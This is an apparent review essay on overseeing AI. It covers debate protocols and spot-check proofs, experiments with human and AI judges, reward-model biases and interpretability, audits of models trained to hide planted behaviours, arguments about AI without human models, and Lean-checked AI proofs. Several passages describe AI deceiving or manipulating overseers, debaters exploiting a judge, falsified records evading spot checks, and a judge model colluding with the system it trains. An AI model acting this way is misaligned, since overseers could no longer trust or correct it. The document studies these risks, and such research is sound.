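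1. The AI carries out the agreed instructions, predicts each human answer it needs, and records all the questions and answers. It then sends the judge a short code computed from the record, so that it cannot alter the record later.
2. The AI uses standard cryptographic methods to prove that the instructions really lead from the recorded answers to its verdict. This step needs no human judgement.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random and asks people whether the recorded answers are right.

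If the verdict is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. With ε = 0.05, the judge asks 40 questions and misses every wrong answer with probability at most 0.95^40, or about 13%. Three independent runs would take 120 questions and reduce that probability to about 0.2%. These numbers don't depend on the length of the record.

The other kind uses an oracle that follows a low-degree polynomial, a formula built from additions and a limited number of multiplications. The judge then needs to ask only one question, because a false record would disagree with the formula almost everywhere. Engineers can convert any database into such a formula, but as in Shamir's proof, the judge has to ask about a random value that corresponds to no real yes/no question, so this method does not cover human judgement.

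Robustness is a more plausible assumption. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes anyway, so a verdict that a few human answers could overturn isn't very meaningful. This argument is good when applied to reviews of a large literature, but much weaker for a contract, where one terrible clause can ruin a tenant.

They also suggest that designers could make a task robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. In the contract example, this makes the answer on each clause more reliable, but the verdict still depends on a tiny share of the answers. One wrong answer out of 1,000 (0.1%) reverses the verdict when one lawyer reads each clause. When five lawyers read each clause, it takes three wrong answers on the same clause, out of 5,000 answers (0.06%).

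The single-prover method is also weaker than Li and colleagues' protocol when the truth is close to the threshold. Suppose 49 of 99 papers support the assumption. The AI can falsify one entry, claim a majority of 50, and escape a spot check of a dozen papers about 88% of the time. In a sensitivity-limited debate, that claim would lose at once. Nobody yet knows how many realistic tasks are robust enough, and Chen and colleagues list this as an open question. They also leave open how to check work for which people can't write instructions.

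### Debates with real judges

All these theorems assume a judge who answers questions correctly, so we need experiments to learn what happens with real judges. In earlier experiments, debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but it was less reliable when everyone had the same information.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life. A total of 507 people took part across all the experiments. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The study also tested debates with AI judges. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

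| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Debate improved people's accuracy by 16 points. When a single AI argued for one answer, true or false, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is encouraging for debate, but the people judging the debates started below the 50% expected from a coin toss, partly because the team had made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Debate seems to have corrected some misconceptions without making its judges reliable.

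Combining judges helped. When groups of people voted after reading a debate, with more confident members' votes counting for more, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was also informative, since people who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

The results for AI judges matter because AI judges are much cheaper than human ones. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be chance, but Gemma's was too large to be chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. Adding the critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings and made no measurable difference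 in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. Longer debates brought no measurable benefit, so a single critique may give most of the value with less effort.

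### What debaters learn about their judge

Training against a judge can reward a debater for finding the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. RLAIF is RLHF with AI feedback in place of human feedback. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers had them and could measure how far the judge's scores drifted from the truth.

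When the judge read only the solutions, the scores it gave kept rising during training while fewer solutions were correct. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed about as good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The peak was only slightly higher with a critic, but the model also stayed near it. That matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

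This worked only after the team limited the length of the critiques. In early runs, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, including those about correct solutions, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of 150 words solved the problem but prevented the critic from explaining subtle points. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. Here the designers could see the weakness and knew how to block it, which will not always be true.

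People have similar weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side repeated an early framing, padded its argument, committed logical fallacies or used jargon. These rhetorical tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30% of readers identified the side using the trick, and those who did were less likely to believe it.

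The experiment may overstate the danger. The team rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches, so the opponent had no chance to point out the tricks, and it kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge. But the manipulative debater was following simple written instructions, and training against thousands of human verdicts could produce much more effective tricks.

Speaking order appeared to have an even larger effect. People were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each, so some of this difference may come from the stories.

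### The assumption of good human input

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to show that such weaknesses are small enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a full safety case would need. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results.

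Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument and counterargument to the end and asks a simulated human judge about each. This process would take far too much computation to run, but a good debate protocol should reach nearly the same verdict by following a single line of argument. The safety case then needs the imaginary process's verdict to be true, which depends on what they call good human input.

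That assumption requires that people's judgements not be systematically wrong by more than some tolerable amount, and that the model simulating those people not be systematically wrong about them. Buhl and colleagues worry less about random mistakes.

The theorems offer little protection against mistakes that people share. Suppose 45 of the 99 papers really support the statistical assumption, but people also accept 21 others because everyone mistakes the same invalid test for a valid one. The defender can then claim 66 supporting papers, which passes the sensitivity check. People will confirm the defender's answer however often the challenger samples. The verdict is false even though the defender hasn't misreported any human judgements.

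Limits on sensitivity help with small shared mistakes. If people wrongly accepted only five extra papers, the defender could claim no more than 50 and would lose. The limits fail when the shared mistake is larger than the margin the protocol demands. Nobody can tell from the human answers when this happens, because the protocol treats those answers as the truth.

Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates to measure human error. In mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers, though people may do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check. In other fields, researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. They would also have to decide how much systematic error is tolerable, which is still an open problem. To make the task easier, the safety case leaves out questions that involve value judgements, where shared mistakes seem more likely,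 even though these are the questions for which alignment researchers turned to human judgement.

A capable model simulating the judge might also deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Buhl and colleagues would try to show that the judge model is incapable of this, but they aren't sure this argument would work for a judge capable enough to be useful. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case and concede that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

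Suggestions for improving debate include giving judges better tools and letting debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong. To block those questions, someone would first have to find out which ones they are.

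## Making models of human judgement readable

Designers could more easily find the questions that people get wrong if they could see how people, or the models standing in for them, reach their answers. Seeing this might also let debate put fewer questions to the judge, since Li and colleagues' lower bound on that number holds only for a black-box judge. Researchers have tried writing down the judge's standards, scoring named attributes, looking inside reward models and modelling how people decide.

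### Written principles

In Constitutional AI, designers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to criticise and compare answers. A rubric similarly lists criteria for judging answers to a single question. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give points for naming the warning signs and deduct points for a wrong dose.

A list like this records what its writers want, which may not be how raters judge. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) works backwards, from raters' choices to principles:

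1. A language model reads a pair of answers, sees which one the rater chose, and suggests principles that could explain the choice.
2. A clustering program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each principle to every pair and records whether it favours the chosen answer, the other one or neither.
4. The designers keep the most useful principles, and a language model uses them to predict choices on new pairs.

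*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) notes that the results depend heavily on the first step, in which the model bases each suggestion on a single pair of answers. If a rater chose a pancake recipe because it was clearer, the model might instead suggest "prefer answers that mention maple syrup".

Even a list of good principles is incomplete without a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Suppose accuracy favours answer A, while brevity and warmth favour answer B. A majority vote among the principles picks B, but a rule that puts accuracy first picks A.

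In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using three preference datasets and six language models. They recovered up to 30 principles at a time, combined them in several ways, and checked the predictions against choices they had held back. They also tried a refined method that discards weak principles early and rewrites doubtful ones. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions; guessing would score 50.

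| How the principles are combined | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| Most accurate applicable principle wins | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote gave the same answer only 73% of the time, and refining the principles raised this to 78%. Clifford and colleagues suspect that the language model did better at first because it filled gaps in the list with its own preferences, which would mean that part of its accuracy came from another black box.

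The wording of a principle doesn't fully determine its meaning. When two different models agreed that a principle applied to a pair of answers, they agreed on which one it favoured about 72% of the time. A single model asked twice made the same choice about 80% of the time.

A decision tree spells out what to do in every case, but it can become too big to read. Clifford and colleagues proved that a tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote of an odd number d of principles needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, which is 32,768 for 31 principles. A tree that checks the same 31 principles in a fixed order needs only 63 endpoints, but it can't weigh several weak reasons against a strong one.

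The disagreements show which pairs the principles don't settle. If a pair's verdict changes when the designers change the combining rule, a person can review that pair before anyone trains on it.

### Scoring named attributes

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one number. A more readable kind scores several named attributes and adds them up with weights. Suppose a developer fits such a model to raters' choices and gets

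score = 1.0 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 0.6 × (length in hundreds of words)

A correct answer of 100 words scores 1.6, and a wrong answer of 300 words scores 1.8. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the wrong answer wins 55% of the time. An opaque reward model with the same preferences would give the same scores, but the developer would have to guess why the wrong answer scored higher. Here the weights show that about 167 extra words make up for being wrong. If the developer sets the length weight to zero, the correct answer wins 73% of the time.

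The weights can mislead if the list of attributes is incomplete. Longer answers often cover more of the question, so if coverage isn't on the list, a preference for it shows up as a weight on length. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wants small classes, but the choice is equally consistent with a preference for names early in the alphabet.

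*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) derives the attributes from the data. The method turns each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such numbers into a few recurring patterns, then represents each difference with about four out of 32 features. A language model names the features, and a regression estimates how each one affects raters' choices when length is held constant.

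They tested this on seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, and compared it with a standard reward model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the named features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The named features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. That shortfall is large if the goal is to replace the reward model, but acceptable if it is to find out what is in the data.

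Some of the patterns were alarming. On LMArena, a website where the public votes on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the refused requests were often toxic. Other patterns were less serious. *UNMASK* (2026), a similar search for misleading patterns, found an odds ratio of 2.0 for length in a part of a benchmark meant to be neutral.

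A feature's name can also mislead. In one dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that these answers brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. Someone reading only the weights would conclude that the raters disliked environmentalism, although 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

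Making a model readable doesn't always make it less accurate. Wojtowicz and colleagues had about 900 people make 20 choices each, half between responses to moral dilemmas and half between films. For each topic, language models had identified ten named dimensions, such as "privacy" or "emotional depth". A preference model restricted to these dimensions predicted held-out choices 8.1 points better on dilemmas and 6.8 points better on films than one restricted to ten random directions. It also did at least as well as principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data that produces dimensions without names.

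Chatbot answers seem harder to describe with named dimensions. Fifteen dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among the answers, while ten captured about 15% for dilemmas or films. The experiments with people did not cover chatbot answers.

### Looking inside reward models

Most reward models in use were not built to be readable, so researchers try to interpret them afterwards. To show why, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* gives the joking example that, for all anyone knows, curse words lower the reward and wedding-related words raise it. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for such patterns in a reward model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading an answer.

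*SparseRM* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a small preference model that judges truthfulness. Four of the ten most prominent features concern whether a statement is correct, including one labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks". *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so developers can trace each score to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) tests whether its safety-related features are meaningful by using them to choose which training data to corrupt or clean.

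A cruder method needs only one direction in the activations. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took correct answers to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model pad them to 477. The average difference between the activations for long and short versions gives a "length direction" p. To remove length from the activations h of any other answer, they compute

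h_new = h − (p · h)p

If h is (3, 4) and p is (0, 1), for example, the result is (3, 0).

They tested five reward models and found a length bias in all of them, though not always in favour of longer answers. An older model gave padded answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Removing the length direction reduced the bias in both cases without making the models less accurate on the short answers.

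The same method partly worked for hedging. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%, and removing the "uncertainty direction" recovered some of the loss. The method did not work well for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, probably because no single direction captures it. This matters because sycophancy is closer than hedging to what people worry about in systems trained for approval.

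Editing a reward model can also save money. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) took reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and suppressed fewer than 2% of their neurons, all linked to known biases. Language models trained on the edited models' judgements performed about as well as those trained on judgements from a leading reward model with 70 billion parameters. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts the correction to each new dataset, because an attribute that is irrelevant in one may matter in another.

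All of these edits start from a known bias. To find new ones, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose and refine possible biases. They found that a leading open reward model often favoured answers with redundant spacing, a bias few people would have thought to check for.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. From 50 pairs of answers, the researchers identified six suspicious patterns in its scoring, including preferences for padding and "polished prestige style". They then retrained the reward model on examples in which the worse answer had these features. Its score on a test of resistance to such features rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the features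 added only 2.5 points. On two other reward models, it added 3.1 and 0.4 points.

### Searching for planted behaviour

Nobody has a full list of a real model's biases, so researchers test auditors by planting something in a model for them to find. Developers could similarly test an AI critic with planted errors.

In one such game, the target was a language model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. *Diff Mining* (2026) examines which words become more likely after this training. "Chocolate" stood out because one of the false beliefs was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. "Kotlin", a programming language named in another belief, also stood out. Words for colours stood out when the auditors used Spanish or multilingual text, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish that an auditor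 using only English might have missed.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, in 56 language models and trained them not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. This rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, in which another AI wrote many varied openings for the target to continue.

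That tool treats the target as a black box. Tools that read or change activations did worse overall, although they helped with some of the easier targets. Sparse autoencoders made little difference, and pushing the activations towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The auditor was partly responsible, because it sometimes failed to use good evidence from its tools.

These were language models rather than reward models, and planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Still, the results suggest caution about a clean audit. Suppose an auditor finds 58% of hidden behaviours, never raises a false alarm, and starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has a hidden behaviour. After finding nothing, the auditor should still think there is about a 30% chance that it has one.

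### Modelling how people decide

People may not decide by adding up scores, so even a perfectly readable reward model, which describes only scores, may not show how they decide. A cognitive model starts from a theory of how people decide and uses their choices to fill in the details.

Suppose a doctor has to choose which of two patients gets a kidney. If one patient would gain at least five more years of life than the other, the doctor chooses that patient. Otherwise, the doctor chooses the one who has waited longer. If patient A would gain four more years than patient B, but B has waited two years longer, the doctor picks B. If A would gain six more years than B, the doctor picks A, even if B has waited eight years longer.

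A model that adds up weighted attributes can't represent this sensibly. A year of waiting would have to count for more than two years of life to fit the first choice, but less than three-quarters of a year to fit the second. Only negative weights fit both choices, and they would mean that the doctor prefers to help patients who would benefit less and have waited less. A cognitive model with a threshold fits both choices easily, and the doctor could read it and object to the five-year threshold.

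*Position*, a 2026 paper calling for AI that mirrors human reasoning, cites interviews in which many people described threshold rules that no weighted sum can capture.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes resource rationality, another cognitive model that explains mistakes, which treats people as weighing good results against the effort of thinking. Suppose a rater is right 70% of the time after skimming two answers and 90% after reading them carefully, and careful reading takes effort equivalent to 0.3 units of value. If being right is worth 1 unit, skimming yields 0.7 and careful reading 0.6, so the rater skims. If being right is worth 5 units, skimming yields 3.5 and careful reading 4.2, so the rater reads carefully. A developer with this model would trust the rater's choices more when the stakes were high, and would not mistake errors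 from skimming for preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the choices alone can't show that the rater made those errors to save effort.

*Position* argues that people will want AI systems that reason as they do, at least for serious decisions. It reports a survey in which 150 Americans compared three imaginary systems of equal accuracy: one that reasons like a thoughtful, informed person, one that reasons in an unfamiliar way but explains its reasoning accurately, and one that can't explain itself. A clear majority preferred the human-like system in 5 of 16 areas, including bail decisions and military targeting, but few people cared how an AI predicts the weather.

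The paper also answers several objections. Its evidence on levels of abstraction contradicts the claim that neural networks already resemble brains. In response to the objection that only performance should matter, the paper accepts that accuracy comes first but adds that people can correct reasoning they recognise, which seems right.

The reply to a third objection, that human-like reasoning would reduce accuracy, is weaker. According to the paper, there is no reason in principle for a trade-off, and it mentions an early case without one. But existing cognitive models tend to fail outside the narrow area they were built for, and the survey simply told people that the systems were equally accurate. Another difficulty is that the aim is to copy how people would reason with enough time and information, while most data record how they reasoned with the time and information they had.

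Critics also object that modelling one person would take too much data. The paper suggests starting with narrow tasks and asking people to explain their choices, so that each choice reveals more. How much the explanations help depends on how far they can be trusted.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

The main objection to all these methods is that a readable account of a judgement may not describe what produced it. A hiring manager might sincerely say she values a wide range of educational backgrounds and still keep choosing people from elite universities. A model built from her explanation would misrepresent her choices. Using her choices instead would give the model a bias she might reject.

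Some raters had written down their reasons, so Movva and colleagues could compare those explanations with the raters' choices. Of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the features that distinguished the two answers. But 33.3% matched when the researchers substituted features that did not distinguish them. If a third of explanations would match by chance, only about 41% of the 5,000 matched for some other reason. The explanations that didn't match could still be accurate, since many were brief and the features leave a lot out. Nor does a match prove that the stated reason drove the choice. Movva and colleagues cite a well-known 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson on how badly people describe their own reasoning.

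People can also be poor judges of a model's account of them. In one version of the film experiment, Wojtowicz and colleagues let participants approve or delete the model's guesses about their taste. Participants clearly preferred the corrected profile, but the corrections did not improve its predictions. In the moral dilemmas, the same kind of correction raised accuracy by 4.5 points. A developer who asked only whether people recognised themselves in the profile would have missed this difference.

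Explanations written by language models have the same weakness. *Position* cites research showing that the reasoning a model writes out often differs from the computation behind its answer. It also warns that a model trained on a constitution may quote its principles without having used them.

He et al. tested explanations of reward scores by editing the answers and checking whether the scores changed as predicted. If an answer scored higher because it gave step-by-step instructions, adding steps to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing them from the higher-scoring one should lower it. Explanations by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, passed both tests only 35–38% of the time. Explanations by models trained on the results of such tests passed 38–48% of the time. Some failures may come from clumsy editing, but a developer who accepted every plausible explanation would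 often be wrong.

### What a partial account can expose

These results are evidence against treating a readable account of a judge as complete. They matter less to a developer looking for particular mistakes, who can test each suspected mistake separately. Fein and colleagues, for example, changed the length of correct mathematics answers and found that some reward models penalised the longer ones. They did not need a theory of how the models assess mathematics to show this.

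The LMArena votes against refusals are the best example. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest, so that the refusal counted as the better answer. A reward model trained on the original votes got 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard test right, where guessing would score 25%. A model trained with the reversed labels got 46.2% right and did about as well as the first on everything else. The features explain only part of how people vote on LMArena, but they were enough to find the harmful examples.

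But the votes accurately recorded that people preferred the unsafe answers. The repair came from the researchers, who decided that those people were wrong.

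## Building AI without human models

Developers can avoid training AI on mistaken votes by not training it on votes at all. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant call for more research on powerful AI that works without any model of people, partly because such AI would be easier to audit.

### What a human model could make worse

Developers may mistakenly build a system slightly different from the one they designed, so Kumar and Garrabrant want every system close to the intended design to be safe too. They argue that a mistake is more dangerous in a system whose behaviour depends on what people want.

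Their toy example is an objective with the wrong sign. This would make a puzzle-solving AI useless because it would try to fail, but an AI meant to give people what they want would try to give them the opposite, which could be horrific. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward and one other sign, and the two changes together kept the text fluent. OpenAI had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

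An AI that pursued puzzle-solving without limit could still be a disaster, for instance if it took resources that people need to live. But Kumar and Garrabrant think the very worst outcomes depend on information about people, because an AI has to know something about suffering to cause it on purpose.

Knowledge of people also helps an AI manipulate them. An AI trying to hide its actions or break into a secure computer benefits from knowing what its overseers tend to overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant think only a small change separates a system that models people accurately from one that manipulates them.

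An AI that cares about people is also vulnerable to threats against them. A blackmailer could extort an AI that wants hostages to live, but threatening hostages would have no effect on a chess program. Kumar and Garrabrant list this among the risks from bugs because it involves poor security. Critics of their post replied that any agent with goals faces threats, even without bugs, and that an AI without human values might also make threats.

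A further worry is that a very detailed simulation of a person might share whatever makes people matter morally, such as the ability to feel pain. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of minds inside a computer "mind crime". If full simulations did matter morally, using them to answer Hugh's tram question would create 19,531 people for 15 minutes each. A network that predicts which of two answers a rater will pick seems much less likely to raise this problem.

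A system built to predict people, who make plans, might also develop a subagent of the kind Cohen and Hutter discuss. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling increases this risk only slightly.

### What the designers would give up

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that an AI without human models may not be very useful. Even if it could prove any theorem or build materials atom by atom, somebody would still have to use these abilities to bring about a better future, and giving everyone access to them would not obviously do so.

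The designers would also have to specify each task themselves, because nobody knows how to build an AI that can work out the details of a vague request without modelling the people who made it. For a transit system, engineers can measure reliability and travel times without asking anyone's opinion. But residents also care whether stations feel safe at night and whether a new line cuts a neighbourhood in half, and explicit objectives usually leave out something like this.

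One critic of the post argued that a very useful AI would have to know a lot about people, because it needs a great many facts about what they want. Ten yes/no facts about what a city wants, for example, are enough to pick one transit design out of 1,024. With only four of those facts, the AI would still have 64 designs to choose from.

Some information about people will reach an AI even if its designers try to keep it out. A transit AI could work out when people sleep from the hours they travel. Even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them, especially if that person chose them to resemble problems people care about.

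Finally, modelling people may be the best way to do many tasks. If developers want an AI to match some human ability, copying how people think may be the quickest way to get it, and the copy may include human preferences.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim that their reasons outweigh these difficulties. They conclude that designers should decide early whether to model humans, because it should be done very well or not at all. They suggest training AI in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video, and they want more work on systems that people can safely interrupt and on ways to measure side effects. The critic replied that such work makes an AI safe without making it useful, and that using it would bring the human models back.

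### Garrabrant and Shah

Garrabrant later decided that the post had left out the best argument. He made that argument in a 2021 conversation with Shah, who had disagreed with the post.

Suppose an AI's job is to design a better battery, and engineers can tell roughly what it is thinking about. If it starts thinking about its supervisors, the engineers can stop it, because the job doesn't require that. An AI that advises people has to think about them constantly, so the engineers would need to know whether it is working out how to help or manipulate them. Garrabrant thought that twenty years of serious effort might let engineers separate thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he saw no hope of separating honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

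Shah agreed that manipulation would be harder to spot in a system that models people, but he was much more optimistic about catching it. He expected human oversight of an AI's reasoning to make it much safer, so he had little reason to give up that oversight, even though an AI under it will learn something about its overseers. The main crux is probably whether oversight will work, since someone who expects it to fail has good reason to look for AI that needs less of it.

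They also disagreed about where human models come from. Shah thought the task matters more than the source of the feedback. An AI that sells insurance has to understand customers, however its developers train it. An AI doesn't need to understand people to do physics, so Shah thought even iterated amplification, which learns from people like Hugh, could produce a physics AI that knows little about humans.

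Garrabrant answered that iterated amplification asks people to supervise the reasoning as well as the answers, and Shah changed his mind on this point. Feedback on results can contain almost no information about people. In the battery example, a machine can measure how long the battery lasts. But if a chemist gives feedback on the process by rating each step of the AI's reasoning, the ratings also depend on which arguments the chemist finds clear and which mistakes the chemist tends to miss, and the AI can learn both.

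Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might give a physics AI ten times as much information about people, though he said he made up the number. For an AI that works in sales, he thought the increase might be 1%. So he still thought the task matters most, but accepted that the feedback matters too when the task has little to do with people.

Giving feedback only on results is also risky. Nobody shows the AI how to reason, so it has to find its own way, much as evolution did, and may end up reasoning in ways that people can't follow. Garrabrant did not claim to know whether this risk was better or worse than the risk of manipulation. Because the two are so different, he wanted researchers to study both, and he thought they were neglecting AI without human models.

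Shah also worried about what would happen as such an AI improved. If it was only somewhat more capable than people, its ignorance of them would probably make it safer. A far more capable AI that wanted more resources would have a reason to learn about people, could do so quickly, and could then deceive them. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on such systems forever.

Finally, Shah and Garrabrant disagreed about whether the plan could work at all. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that an AI can do some useful science without knowing much about people. But Shah doubted that developers could train an AI to reason well about science in general without learning from people, and neither he nor Garrabrant had a convincing account of how to use such an AI. Garrabrant's example, which he called silly, was to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent brain scanning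 and run HCH with simulated people. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as Garrabrant's. Garrabrant also expected his own approach to fail, but he was pessimistic about every plan and so more willing to explore an unlikely one.

### Automatic feedback on top of human text

Developers now use much more feedback that doesn't come from people. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and gives the reward, for example by running tests on code or comparing a number with the known solution. According to Li and colleagues, such rewards are among the main causes of recent progress in AI.

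The systems that receive this feedback still contain human models. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that the method starts from language models already trained on large amounts of text. People wrote most of that text, and predicting what a person will write next requires some grasp of what people know, want and believe. Garrabrant's simple alarm, which goes off whenever an AI thinks about people, would be of little use for such a model. The model's developers would again have to distinguish honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

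This supports Shah's doubts about building capable AI without learning from people. It also fits the post's warning about performance, since human text proved a very good starting point.

Automatic feedback still removes part of the problem. A program that checks proofs doesn't give higher marks for charm or confidence, so training on its feedback doesn't reward flattery, even if the model can already please human raters.

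### What people still check in a proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how far automatic checking can go. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At twenty pages an hour, one person would need about six years of full-time work to read them.

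Lean's users certified the proof in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that formal statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
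4. Every step is valid, according to several proof checkers written in different programming languages.

People had to choose and run all of these checks, but only the first depends on their judgement of what something means. That judgement was also unusually independent. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, well before Alpöge released the proof, so they could not have adjusted the statement to suit Claude. A longer proof would not add to the human work either, since the statement would be the same.

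A separate check by Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the proof for human readers. The 265-page draft still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove, so mathematicians know that the result is true but can't yet fully explain why.

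Claude is still not an AI without human models, since it learned from human text and Alpöge guided it for months. But the check did not depend on whether the proof looked convincing to anyone, so a bad proof written to impress mathematicians would have failed.

Many statements are harder to check than this one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a short formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

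for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although it would reject any proof of it.

An expert can spot that mistake in seconds, but a statement may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in the theorem's statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most difficult definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that the code stated the theorem correctly was that Axiom's system had proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

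Readers can also overestimate what a formal proof covers. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the mathematics papers it published in October 2026. Xena reports that for about 38 of them, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but someone who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume that its main theorem had been checked.

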